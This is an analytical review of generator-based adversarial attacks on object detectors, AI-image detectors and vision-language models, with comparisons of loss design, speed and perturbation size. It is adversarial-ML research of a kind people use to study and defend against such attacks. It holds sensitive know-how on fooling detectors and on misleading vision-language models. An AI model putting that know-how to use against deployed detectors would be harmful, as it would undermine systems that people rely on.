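A generator's loss can exceed the lowest possible for each image because its network cannot represent a good enough function, training did not find the best weights, or weights that suit the training images work less well on new ones. Suppose the lowest possible loss for each image averages 1.0 on both training and new images. The best possible weights would give the generator an average loss of 1.4 on the training images, but training stops at 1.6, and the loss on new images is 2.1. Of the total gap of 1.1, limited capacity accounts for 0.4, imperfect training for 0.2 and poorer performance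 on new images for 0.5.

Researchers have measured the amortisation gap in variational autoencoders, which are image models with an encoder network that predicts a probability distribution for each image. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) separates this gap from the approximation gap, the error that remains even with the best distribution of the permitted kind. A similar error occurs in attacks with a perturbation budget ε. If no perturbation within ε hides a face, the generator did not cause the failure.

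*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that the two gaps were about equal on MNIST, but that the amortisation gap was much larger than the other on CIFAR's more varied photographs. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalises worse, so enlarging the network may reduce one part of the gap and increase another.

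According to Amos, models that predict the whole solution at once tend to work best when solutions are predictable, the inputs are not too varied and the output has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Bose and Aarabi's generator outputs far more, at 1.44 million values. However, its inputs were unusually uniform because every test image was a cropped face, which may partly explain why it did so well.

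The generator probably also benefits from needing to find only one of the many perturbations that hide a given face. The existence of many solutions is a reason to train it on the detector's loss rather than to copy the results of per-image attacks. If changing a pixel by either +5 or −5 would fool the detector, a generator trained to match both examples under a squared error would output their average, which is no change. Amos lists multiple solutions as a weakness of training by imitation.

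### When a per-image attack does worse

The inequality compares a generator with exact per-image minima, which a real attack does not reach in one step or even ten. In the one-pixel example, the generator's output for the middle image is 2 and its loss is 1. Gradient descent from δ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum at each step. Its loss is still 1.5 after four steps and falls below the generator's only at the fifth.

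More gradient descent steps may not be enough on a real detector, because the loss is non-convex and the optimisation can get stuck. Amos suggests that an amortised model may succeed in such cases because it can use what it learned from other problems. For instance, a generator might have learned from thousands of faces that a certain pattern around the eyes works, even though the gradient on a particular image does not initially point towards it.

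The inequality also applies only to the loss that both attacks minimise. It does not guarantee that the per-image attack gives a lower mAP, and it does not apply to success on a different victim.

### One perturbation for every image

Chow and colleagues included a universal attack in the TOG family. TOG-universal starts with a single perturbation and goes through the training images one by one. For each image it computes a further change that makes objects vanish, adds this change to the shared perturbation and clips the result to the budget. The attack used 12,800 training images and up to 50 passes through them, with the same budget of 8 grey levels as the per-image attack. These are the resulting mAP scores:

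| Dataset | Victim | No attack | TOG-vanishing, per image | TOG-universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 0.31 | 14.16 |
| PASCAL VOC | YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.51 | 0.58 | 20.44 |
| PASCAL VOC | SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 31.80 |
| PASCAL VOC | SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 46.17 |
| COCO | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 54.89 | 0.51 | 12.73 |

A single pattern removes most of YOLOv3's accuracy but less than half of SSD512's. The per-image attack is much stronger in every row. Since both attacks have the same budget and goal, most of the difference presumably comes from using one perturbation for all images. The table has no generator trained under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the lost attack strength an image-dependent perturbation would recover.

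Chow and colleagues call TOG-universal a black-box attack because applying it requires no access to the victim, but it needs the victim's gradients during training, as Bose and Aarabi's "semi-whitebox" generator does.

### The break-even point

A learned attack saves time only if the attacker uses it on enough images to recover the time spent on training. The break-even number of images is

$$N = \frac{T_{\text{training}}}{t_{\text{per-image attack}} - t_{\text{generator}}}$$

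Against YOLOv3 with the MobileNet backbone, TOG-universal took 8 hours to train and 0.00136 seconds per image to apply, while TOG-vanishing took 0.37 seconds per image. The universal perturbation therefore saves about 0.369 seconds per image, so it takes about 78,000 images to make up the 8 hours of training.

Bose and Aarabi do not report how long their generator took to train, so the 10 hours used here is only an illustration. The Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 6.3 seconds per image in their test, so compared with it, the generator would make up its training time after at most 5,700 images. FGSM took only a thousandth of a second longer per image than the generator, so making up the training time would take 36 million images.

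N accounts only for time, not for how well the attacks work. It also holds only if the victim stays the same, and an attacker may have to retrain whenever the victim's owner updates its weights. A learned attack can still be worthwhile long before it saves time overall, because the training can be done in advance. An attacker on live video at 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds per frame, so an attack that takes 0.37 seconds is too slow however few frames there are.

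### A test on detectors of AI-generated images

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) compares learned and per-image attacks on detectors that judge whether a whole image is AI-made. Unlike object detectors, these do not locate objects, so they have no proposals to attack.

The learned attack, Tricker, is a network with about 8 million weights that redraws an image so that a frozen detector classifies it as real. Awad and colleagues trained a separate Tricker on 4,000 images for each combination of four detectors and five image models. They compared it with MIG and MuMoDIG, two per-image attacks designed to transfer between models, and with PGD.

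Before the attacks, the detectors recognised 90.4% of AI-made images on average. The generator, Tricker, reduced this to 0.71%, while the per-image attacks reduced it to 1.56% (MIG), 0.35% (MuMoDIG) and 2.9% (PGD). Tricker could do better than two of the three because none of the per-image attacks finds the exact minimum. The comparison is not entirely even, since the per-image attacks were limited to changes of 16 grey levels, whereas Tricker had no fixed limit, only a penalty on distortion. Tricker's score may also be slightly too good because its results on held-out images determined when training stopped.

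Tricker needed 13 milliseconds per image. Its break-even point depended strongly on the victim:

| Detector | Training time | MIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 images | 5.55 s | 1,730 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 images | 2.16 s | 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 images | 2.35 s | 4,998 images |
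| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 images | 0.49 s | 5,954 images |

Training was fastest against GramNet, but the break-even point was the highest, because GramNet's gradients are so quick to compute that per-image attacks are fast too.

The study also gives some evidence about what makes up the amortisation gap. Awad and colleagues compared three network designs of similar size. By the third pass through the data, all three fooled the detector almost every time, but they differed in how faithfully they reproduced the image. When the penalty on distortion is low, a less suitable network seems to reduce image quality before it reduces the attack's success rate.

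Trickers trained on one image model usually worked on images from the others. But D³ still recognised 42.6% of BigGAN's images as AI-made when the trickers had been trained on the other four models. MIG and MuMoDIG don't have this weakness with unfamiliar images because they optimise on each image they attack.

Tricker was also less robust to later image processing. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the detectors' recognition rate to 55.1% even without an attack. When the image was compressed after the attack, the rate was 32.2% for Tricker, 0.46% for MIG and 2.8% for MuMoDIG. When it was instead enlarged to twice its size, the rates were 13.9%, 1.6% and 0.44%, respectively. These figures exaggerate the effect of processing on Tricker, because four-fifths of the combinations in its averages use images from a model it was not trained on.

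Tricker was less effective on detectors that the attacks had not been made for, leaving a recognition rate of 68.0%, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. Those two attacks were designed for transfer and had a large budget, so the gap does not necessarily reflect a weakness of generators in general.

Tricker preserved image quality better on average, with an SSIM of 0.95 compared with about 0.83 for MIG and 0.87 for MuMoDIG. Against GramNet, however, both of these per-image attacks scored higher than Tricker. Their large budget probably explains much of the visible noise against other detectors, so the averages do not show that a generator inherently distorts images less.

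### Gradient steps from a generator's output

An attacker can combine the two approaches by using G_θ(x) as the starting point for a few gradient steps. In the one-pixel example, five steps from the generator's output of 2 reduce the loss to 0.11. Starting from 0, it takes ten steps to get that low.

In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this idea to train more robust classifiers with little computation. Their three-layer generator takes an image and the sign of the classifier's gradient, and outputs a starting perturbation for a single FGSM step. They report that classifiers trained on the resulting images were about as robust as those trained on images from PGD, which requires many more gradient computations.

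The generator learns from the perturbation after the FGSM step, so its training accounts for that step. Amos notes that this usually requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. FGSM avoids them because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the training signal reaches the generator only through the starting point.

The strongest evidence for such hybrids comes from attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tried to make these models describe one image as if it were another. Their generator, SPARK, refines a perturbation in four passes through the same network, without computing gradients. PRAFAttack, an existing attack, then starts from that perturbation and uses gradients from three surrogate networks.

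PRAFAttack succeeded 63.4% of the time with 50 gradient steps from SPARK's output, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from a random start. SPARK alone succeeded 54.9% of the time. With the same number of steps, starting from SPARK's output raised the success rates of three attacks by 7.4 to 15.3 percentage points, averaged over six victims. Shahgir and colleagues found similar gains on types of objects absent from SPARK's training data.

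If a better start only saved time, its advantage should shrink with more steps. A gain that large after 300 steps suggests that SPARK also leads the attack to different perturbations that transfer better. However, the attacks had probably not converged by then, since success rates can keep rising even after 1,000 steps.

Neither study attacked an object detector, but the method is easy to adapt to one. After the generator's pass, the attacker would run Faster R-CNN on the altered image and take gradient steps only if it still found a face. In Bose and Aarabi's test, only three of the 600 images would have needed these steps at a threshold of 70%. However, the attacker would again need access to the victim, or to a good surrogate, for every image.

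## Generators that corrupt the detector's internal features

Bose and Aarabi train their generator on the class scores of proposals, which a one-stage detector does not have. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) also target the features that a detector computes before it predicts any boxes. They call their attack the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA). "Unified" means that one altered image should defeat both Faster R-CNN and SSD, and "efficient" means that making it takes a single forward pass.

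### One backbone in two detectors

UEA relies on different detectors sharing a backbone, as they often do. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN and SSD300 both use VGG-16. UEA attacks two of its layers, conv3-3 and conv4-2 (the third convolution in the third block and the second in the fourth). Faster R-CNN takes its feature map from conv5-3, and SSD makes its first predictions from conv4-3 and the rest from later layers. Every box from either detector therefore depends on the two attacked layers.

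The two backbones have the same architecture but different weights. As Chow and colleagues note, a detector's backbone usually comes from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each detector then continues training, here on PASCAL VOC 2007 for Faster R-CNN and on the 2007 and 2012 sets together for SSD300. A perturbation that corrupts features in one backbone will probably corrupt similar features in the other. UEA computes gradients only through Faster R-CNN, so its results on SSD300 measure how well the attack transfers.

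### The four losses

Wei and colleagues take both of their networks from AdvGAN. The generator is an encoder-decoder with 19 components, and the discriminator is similar to a small ResNet. Their formulas treat the generator's output as a finished image, like that of Baluja and Fischer's re-encoding networks. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.05\,\|x - G(x)\|_2 + \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \sum_m w_m\,\mathcal L_{\text{feature},m}$$

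averaged over the training images. The paper's 2018 version sets the feature weights w to 0.00002 for conv3-3 and 0.00004 for conv4-2.

Those small weights still matter because the feature maps are large. For an image of 300 by 300 pixels, conv3-3 outputs 75 × 75 × 256 values, or 1.44 million. If each value differs from its target by 100, the L2 norm of the difference is 120,000, and the term adds 2.4 to the loss. For comparison, a single proposal whose true class scores 5 higher than the wrong one adds 5 to the class loss.

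UEA's distance term is the L2 norm of the perturbation, whereas Bose and Aarabi use the squared norm. The gradient of the squared norm grows with the perturbation, from a length of 2 at a norm of 1 to a length of 20 at a norm of 10, while the gradient of the plain norm has a length of 1 in both cases. The pull back towards the original image in UEA therefore does not get stronger as the perturbation grows.

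The class loss, taken from DAG, sums the true label's logit minus the logit of a randomly chosen wrong label over all the proposals. Wei and colleagues allow up to 2,000 proposals and keep those with a score above 0.7. If the wrong labels change on every pass, training on average lowers the true class's logit and raises all the others about equally.

DAG drops a proposal from its sum once the label is wrong, but UEA's formula keeps counting it. A proposal with a logit of 6 for the true class and 1 for the wrong class adds the difference, 5, to the sum. If the generator swaps the two logits, the proposal adds −5, and raising the wrong logit to 10 lowers that to −9. The loss can therefore be lower for a worse attack. Two proposals with differences of −9 and 1 sum to −8, even though the second may still be labeled correctly, while two mislabeled proposals with differences of −1 each sum to only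 −2.

### Pulling features towards a random map

The feature loss compares the features X of the altered image at layer m with a random array R of the same size, which stays fixed throughout training:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{feature},m} = \left\|A_m\odot(X_m - R_m)\right\|_2$$

A is a set of attention weights that Wei and colleagues added in the 2019 published version. As in AFOG, these weights are part of the attack, not the victim detector.

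A random target works because it is the same for every image. Suppose a position on the feature map has two values, (8, 1) for a dog and (1, 6) for a car, and the random target is (3, 3). Moving both halfway to the target gives (5.5, 2) and (2, 4.5). The distance between "dog" and "car" falls from 8.6 to 4.3, which makes them harder for the later layers to tell apart. If the generator moved both all the way to the target, the distance would be zero.

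The attention weights concentrate the damage on objects. For each pixel, Wei and colleagues add up the scores of all proposals that cover it and divide by the number of proposals. Suppose an image has five proposals. Three fit closely around a dog, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. A fourth, with a score of 0.5, covers the dog and some grass beside it, and the fifth, with a score of 0.1, covers a patch of sky.

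| Pixel | Scores of the proposals that cover it | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| On the dog | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 3.1 / 5 = 0.62 |
| On the grass beside it | 0.5 | 0.5 / 5 = 0.10 |
| In the patch of sky | 0.1 | 0.1 / 5 = 0.02 |
| Outside all proposals | none | 0 |

The attack then maps these weights onto the coarser grids of the two layers. A feature that differs from its target by 10 counts as 6.2 on the dog and 0.2 in the sky. The norm squares these values before adding them, so the position on the dog contributes 961 times as much to the sum as the position in the sky.

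Small objects probably get little weight because fewer proposals cover them. If 150 of 300 proposals lie on a bus and 3 on a distant pedestrian, all with scores of 0.9, the weight is 0.45 on the bus and 0.009 on the pedestrian. The class loss has a similar bias because it also sums over proposals. Wei and colleagues report results by category but not by object size, so the effect on small objects is unknown.

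The attention weights and the class loss both need a region proposal network, so Chow and colleagues conclude that UEA can attack one-stage detectors only by transfer. But the feature loss without attention needs only a backbone. An attacker could use it to train a generator directly against SSD, or even against a VGG-16 classifier.

### The discriminator

The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is unaltered, and it trains alongside the generator. Its part of the loss is

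$$\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}} = \log D(x) + \log\left(1 - D(G(x))\right)$$

If D gives the original a probability of 0.9 and the altered image 0.2, the sum is −0.33. The discriminator is trained to raise the sum by separating the two images more clearly, while the generator is trained to lower it. If the generator improves until D gives the altered image 0.6, the sum falls to −1.02.

Wei and colleagues print the last term as log D(1 − G(x)), which must be a misprint. This term would train the discriminator to classify a photographic negative of the altered image as real. The discriminator could then maximise both terms by outputting 1 for every image, and the generator would learn nothing from the discriminator. Xiao and colleagues print the term correctly.

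Unlike a norm, a discriminator can respond to where in the image a change appears. If regular grids on clear skies occur only in altered images, the discriminator can learn to recognise them, and training then pushes the generator to put its changes elsewhere.

Like other penalties, the discriminator and distance terms set no hard limit on the perturbation. In the formula above, the discriminator term also has an upper bound. It is −0.69 when D cannot distinguish an altered image from a real one (D = 0.5), and 0 when D classifies the image as altered with certainty. Even if D detects every altered image, the generator's loss is therefore at most 0.69 higher than if the images were undetectable, and a small change in one proposal's logits can offset that. Many implementations have the generator minimise −log D instead, which removes the bound but still allows any pixel to change by a large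 amount.

UEA also lacks AdvGAN's penalty on perturbations whose norm exceeds a chosen bound. When Chow and colleagues tested UEA, they measured a largest pixel change of about 87 grey levels.

Wei and colleagues do not report a version of UEA trained without the discriminator, so how much it helps is unknown. A discriminator improved AdvGAN's attack on MNIST, but attacking photographs with many objects is a very different problem from attacking handwritten digits.

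### Testing the losses separately

Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and obtained the best weights after six epochs. To find out what each attack loss contributes, they also trained one generator without the feature loss and another without the class loss. The published version shows its comparison only as a chart, but the 2018 version, which had no attention weights, gives the numbers. The fifth column here converts PSNR into the approximate root-mean-square change per pixel value:

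| Attack losses | mAP, Faster R-CNN | mAP, SSD300 | PSNR (dB) | Change in grey levels | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.68 | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| Class loss only | 0.09 | 0.48 | 33.34 | 5.5 | 0.90 |
| Feature loss only | 0.03 | 0.17 | 28.83 | 9.2 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.28 | 30.08 | 8.0 | 0.81 |

The feature loss alone gives the strongest attack on both detectors, including Faster R-CNN, for which DAG's class loss was designed. Adding the class loss weakens the attack but makes the image cleaner. Wei and colleagues consider the combination a reasonable balance between attack strength and image quality.

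The perturbations also differ in size, so the comparison does not show that damaging features is a more efficient way to attack. A straight line through the two single-loss generators' results, with mAP plotted against perturbation size, closely predicts the combined generator's results. At a change of 8.0 grey levels, the line gives an mAP of 0.05 for Faster R-CNN and 0.27 for SSD300, and the measured values are 0.05 and 0.28. With only three points this could be a coincidence, but it fits the simpler explanation that larger perturbations do more damage whichever loss produces them. To separate the two explanations, Wei and colleagues would have had to train all three generators to the same PSNR, for instance by adjusting the weight on the distance term.

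The feature loss also cannot explain all of UEA's transfer to SSD300. DAG, which optimises the same class loss on each image, left SSD300 with an mAP of 0.64. The generator trained on the class loss alone reduced it to 0.48, and adding the feature loss reduced it to 0.28. Nearly half of the improvement over DAG therefore came without the feature loss. This is probably partly because DAG's perturbations are much fainter. A generator may also learn patterns that work on many images and, for the same reason, on more than one detector.

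The published version of UEA, which includes the attention weights, gives an mAP of 0.20 on SSD300 and still 0.05 on Faster R-CNN. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) lists UEA's PSNR as 28 decibels, which corresponds to a change of about 10 grey levels. The change was 8.0 in the 2018 version, so a larger perturbation may account for some of the gain, although the two papers may have measured PSNR differently.

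### Attacking video

Speed matters most for video, where an attacker has to alter many frames. Wei and colleagues tested UEA on ImageNet VID, a dataset with 30 classes of objects, 759 training clips and 138 test clips, mostly at 25 or 30 frames per second. They trained both detectors on the dataset and ran them on every frame of the test clips. The published results are:

| | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
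|---|---|---|
| mAP on clean video | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| mAP under UEA | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Share of mAP lost | 93% | 88% |

In the 2018 version, SSD300 still had an mAP of 0.11 after the attack. The attack transferred better to video than to still images, where the published version reduced SSD300's mAP by 71%. Wei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

UEA and the detectors in this test both treat each video frame as a separate image. Many video systems run a detector only on selected key frames and carry the boxes over to the frames in between. Wei and colleagues argue that these systems would fail too, because they build on the same image detectors and are usually less accurate than running one on every frame. The paper does not test this. The argument is plausible for systems that only copy boxes forward, but less convincing for systems that combine evidence over time. If an attack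 hides a car in nine frames out of ten, a detector running at 30 frames per second finds the car three times a second, which may be enough for a tracker to follow it. Average precision does not show whether the remaining detections are spread out in this way.

The reported speed is also unclear. Wei and colleagues give 0.01 seconds per still image, and the 2018 version concludes that a 100-frame video would take one second. The video table in the published version lists 0.3 seconds without explanation. If that is the time per frame, UEA processes about three frames per second, which is too slow for live video. It could also be the time for one second of footage, since 30 frames at 0.01 seconds each take 0.3 seconds, and the attack would then run more than three times as fast as the video plays. The higher figure might also include the time spent loading and saving frames.

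### Stopping when the detector fails

UEA's loss keeps rewarding further damage to an image even after the detector finds nothing in it, because no term switches off when the attack succeeds. The class loss keeps falling as the wrong logits rise, and the feature loss is an unsquared norm, so its gradient does not shrink as the features approach the random map.

*Generate More Imperceptible Adversarial Examples for Object Detection* (Liang, Wei and Cao, 2021) reports that destroying features excessively makes the perturbation visible without improving transfer. Its "more imperceptible" (MI) attack adds a condition for ending the feature destruction and a mechanism that cancels noise. According to Cilloni and colleagues, MI runs a detector to check the image and stops the generator once the image is adversarial, whereas UEA runs for a fixed number of iterations.

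The stopping condition most likely applies during training. Liang and colleagues state that MI makes training four to six times faster. A check during the attack would not speed up training, and it would remove a main advantage of a learned attack, because the attacker would have to run a detector on every new image. If the condition does apply during training, MI resembles Bose and Aarabi's loop, which takes several steps on one face and can move on once the detector no longer detects that face.

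Cilloni and colleagues give the saving as "8.4s to 1.8s" without saying what took that long. The figures are probably training time per image, since UEA needs only a small fraction of a second to alter an image. At 8.4 seconds per image, six passes through 5,011 images take 70 hours, or almost three days, which fits their statement elsewhere that UEA's generator needs several days of training. At 1.8 seconds, it would take 15 hours. The ratio of 4.7 also lies within the range that Liang and colleagues report.

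On that reading, UEA would recover its training time after about 27,000 images and MI after about 5,800, compared with running DAG, a per-image attack that took 9.3 seconds per image in Wei and colleagues' test. Both numbers are rough because the training and attack times may come from different hardware.

Cilloni and colleagues list these results on PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Attack | mAP, Faster R-CNN | mAP, SSD300 | PSNR (dB) |
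|---|---|---|---|
| UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 28 |
| MI | 0.06 | 0.16 | 30 |

Two more decibels mean that the root-mean-square change falls by about a fifth, from roughly 10 grey levels to 8. The fainter perturbation does slightly less damage to Faster R-CNN but more to SSD300. This supports Liang and colleagues' claim that excessive damage to features does not help transfer, and contradicts the pattern in UEA's ablation, where more distortion always meant a stronger attack. However, the evidence is thin, because the mAP on SSD300 differs by only 0.04 and the table seems to combine results from separate papers: its clean Faster R-CNN has an mAP of 0.778, while Wei and colleagues' had 0.70.

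### Later generators

UEA remains a standard reference. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) names it alongside DAG when describing how adversarial attacks spread from classifiers to detectors. But limited searches found no work from 2023 to 2026 that trains a generator of faint perturbations directly against an object detector.

Researchers have continued to develop generators that attack models other than object detectors. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes GE-AdvGAN, a version of AdvGAN for attacking classifiers that is designed to transfer better and produces adversarial images much faster. Awad and colleagues built Tricker, a generator that attacks detectors of AI-made images and trains on the detector's final output rather than its internal features.

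UEA would need different layers today, since few recent detectors use VGG-16. Its assumption of a shared backbone is also harder to meet when the possible victims include YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, DETR with ResNet-50 and DINO with Swin-L. An attacker could train one generator against several backbones at once, as Baluja and Fischer did with classifiers, but each backbone would add its own feature maps, random targets and weights to the loss.

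## Speed and success in direct comparisons

A learned attack should be faster than any per-image attack because it doesn't run the detector. Bose and Aarabi, Wei and colleagues, and Chow and colleagues have each timed a generator against per-image attacks. Only the last two groups also compared how well the attacks worked, and only Chow and colleagues measured how much each attack distorted the image.

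### A thousand images in 1.21 seconds

Bose and Aarabi timed three attacks on 1,000 images, using one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card:

| Attack | 1,000 images | Per image |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 1.21 s | 0.00121 s |
| FGSM | 2.21 s | 0.00221 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | more than 6,300 s | more than 6.3 s |

They describe the gap to FGSM as a speed-up of 45.2%, meaning that the generator takes 45.2% less time.

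The time for FGSM is far too short for a Faster R-CNN. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the victim. Chow and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds for an ordinary detection, which needs only a forward pass. At that speed, the forward passes alone would take 140 seconds for 1,000 images. In the same test, TOG's ten gradient steps took 1.54 seconds, or about 0.15 seconds each. Cilloni and colleagues timed FGSM itself on a Faster R-CNN at 0.139 seconds per image. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured longer times, between 0.76 and 1.12 seconds for a single step of TOG, depending on its goal.

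| Attack | Graphics card | Backbone of the Faster R-CNN | Seconds per gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (Bose and Aarabi's table) | GTX 1080 Ti | VGG-16 | 0.002 |
| FGSM | RTX 3070 | ResNet-50 | 0.139 |
| TOG, average of ten steps | RTX 2080 SUPER | VGG-16 | 0.154 |
| TOG, single step | GTX 1080 | ResNet-50 | 0.76 to 1.12 |

Hardware differences can't explain a gap this large. The GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 2080 SUPER have about the same theoretical peak speed, and the RTX 3070's is higher than both.

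A rough calculation gives the same answer. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 need about 147 billion multiply-add operations for an image of 600 by 800 pixels. A GTX 1080 Ti can do at most about 5.7 trillion of these per second, so the forward pass should take at least 26 milliseconds. Some convolution algorithms save up to three quarters of the multiplications, but the forward pass alone would still take more than 6 milliseconds, while the table gives 2.21 milliseconds for the whole attack.

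Bose and Aarabi may have timed FGSM on smaller images or on a classifier, since their text calls it the fastest classification attack. The Carlini-Wagner time of 6.3 seconds fits this explanation, because it allows about 2,850 steps at 2.21 milliseconds each, a normal number for that attack, but only 42 steps at 0.15 seconds each. Alternatively, the timer may have stopped too early. A program usually sends work to the graphics card and continues without waiting, so a timer that doesn't wait for the card to finish measures only the time taken to queue the work.

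The generator could run in 1.21 milliseconds only if it were a small network. At the card's peak speed, that time allows about 14,000 multiply-and-add operations per pixel of a 600 by 800 image, while one layer of 3 by 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels takes about 37,000 per pixel. A generator could stay within the limit by using few channels or by shrinking the image first.

The table supports the claim that the generator is thousands of times faster than Carlini-Wagner, since even a tenfold error would leave it 500 times faster. Its speed advantage over FGSM is probably much larger than 45%. If the generator's time is right and FGSM actually takes 0.139 seconds, the generator is 115 times faster, and the time saved would offset a hypothetical 10 hours of training after about 260,000 images instead of 36 million. But if the same timing error affected both figures, the ratio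 is unknown.

The table compares only speed, but FGSM would probably have been the weaker attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, which allowed changes of up to 10 grey levels, a single step of TOG's vanishing attack lowered a Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO only from 58.1 to 44.8. FGSM might have done better at hiding one large face in a cropped photograph, which is an easier task.

### UEA against DAG

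Wei and colleagues compared their generator, UEA, with the per-image attack DAG on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both attacks reduced the mAP of the same Faster R-CNN from 0.70 to 0.05. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image and DAG took 9.3, so UEA was 930 times faster.

Wei and colleagues don't name their hardware, but the time they report for DAG is credible. DAG needed 41 steps on average in Xie and colleagues' tests against a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone. If it needed about as many in Wei and colleagues' test, each step took about 0.22 seconds. That is a little slower than a step of TOG, as expected, because DAG keeps ten times the usual number of proposals.

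Wei and colleagues also write that DAG often needs 150 to 200 iterations, but those are its iteration limits for detection and segmentation. At 0.22 seconds per iteration, 150 iterations would take 33 seconds. DAG's measured time was 9.3 seconds, which suggests that it usually stopped much earlier.

The number of steps DAG needs varies widely around the average. In Wei and colleagues' four examples, it took 1 step for a cat, 41 for a boat, 81 for a motorbike and 133 for a cow. At the same speed per step, the cat would take about a fifth of a second and the cow about half a minute. A generator does the same amount of work for every image of a given size, which makes it easier to use on live video, where one slow frame delays all the frames after it.

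Comparing the two attacks by mAP alone is unfair because their perturbations differ in size. Wei and colleagues judged visibility by looking at example images, and found DAG's changes to the motorbike obvious and UEA's changes always imperceptible. Averages over many images suggest the opposite. The 2018 version of UEA changed pixel values by a root-mean-square of 8 grey levels, whereas DAG's perturbations in Xie and colleagues' experiments averaged a fraction of one level. DAG therefore seems to reach the same mAP with a much fainter perturbation, but takes hundreds of times longer to find it.

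### A test of four attacks on one detector

Chow and colleagues ran UEA, TOG, RAP and DAG on the same Faster R-CNN, with a VGG-16 backbone and 600 by 600 pixel inputs. They used the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images and an RTX 2080 SUPER card. The comparison is independent of UEA's developers but not entirely neutral, since Chow and colleagues developed TOG.

Their times include the final detection on the altered image. The third column here subtracts the 0.14 seconds that a detection takes. The sixth converts their L2 norms into a root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value:

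| Attack | mAP | Generation (s) | Total with detection (s) | Largest change (grey levels) | RMS change (grey levels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | – | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 87 | 17 | 0.652 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.54 | 1.68 | 8 | 5 | 0.862 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 3.90 | 4.04 | 21 | 0.9 | 0.994 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.85 | 7.99 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.999 |

The conversion assumes that Chow and colleagues divided the norm by the number of pixels at the detector's input size. This assumption seems right for TOG, because the conversion gives between 5.1 and 5.3 grey levels on all five PASCAL VOC detectors, even though their inputs range from 300 by 300 to 600 by 600 pixels.

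UEA is 10 times faster than TOG when detection time is included and about 50 times faster when it is subtracted. The second ratio is less precise because the published times have only two decimals, so UEA's generation time could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035 seconds. Only the generation time matters to someone who alters photographs before posting them, because they never run the detector.

UEA generates adversarial images about 260 times faster than DAG here (0.03 seconds versus 7.85), compared with 930 times faster in Wei and colleagues' test (0.01 seconds versus 9.3). Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from UEA's times, since DAG's are similar. Nguyen and colleagues cite a third evaluation, by Xu, Zhu and Wang (2020), in which UEA took at most 0.05 seconds per image and DAG and RAP took more than a minute. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but a generation time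 of a few hundredths of a second or less for UEA seems well supported.

The speed advantage also depends on the victim detector, because a faster detector speeds up per-image attacks but not generators. Excluding the final detection, TOG took 0.95 seconds per image against YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone and 0.37 seconds against SSD300. A generator that takes 0.03 seconds per image would be only about 12 times faster than TOG against SSD300.

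Nguyen and colleagues cite a minimum video rate of 10 frames per second for monitoring traffic and 2 to 3 for monitoring people walking through an area. UEA could alter about 33 frames per second. TOG can alter fewer than one per second when attacking Faster R-CNN, but 2.7 when attacking SSD300. The SSD300 rate would be just enough for monitoring people walking if a second graphics card ran the detector.

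UEA was the weakest attack in this test. It removed 73% of the detector's mAP, while the other three removed at least 92%. It also caused by far the most distortion.

### How visible UEA's changes are

These measurements contradict Wei and colleagues' claim that UEA's changes are always imperceptible. A change of 87 grey levels is about a third of the range from black to white, and Chow and colleagues call the perturbation significantly more perceptible than those of the other attacks. Wei and colleagues also expected their attention weights to limit the number of altered pixels, but about 96% of pixels changed in Chow and colleagues' test.

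One reason for the conflict is that Wei and colleagues based their claim on a few example images, while Chow and colleagues averaged over the whole test set. The published version of UEA reports no distance or similarity score, but the 2018 version reports an SSIM of 0.81, which is lower than TOG's score in this test.

Resizing may explain part of the rest. UEA produces 300 by 300 pixel images by default, which Chow and colleagues had to enlarge to 600 by 600. Shrinking and enlarging an image changes it even without an attack. A thin black line on a white wall, for example, can turn grey or disappear, which changes some pixels by more than 100 levels. If Chow and colleagues compared the enlarged image with a sharp 600 by 600 original, they counted this loss of detail as part of the perturbation.

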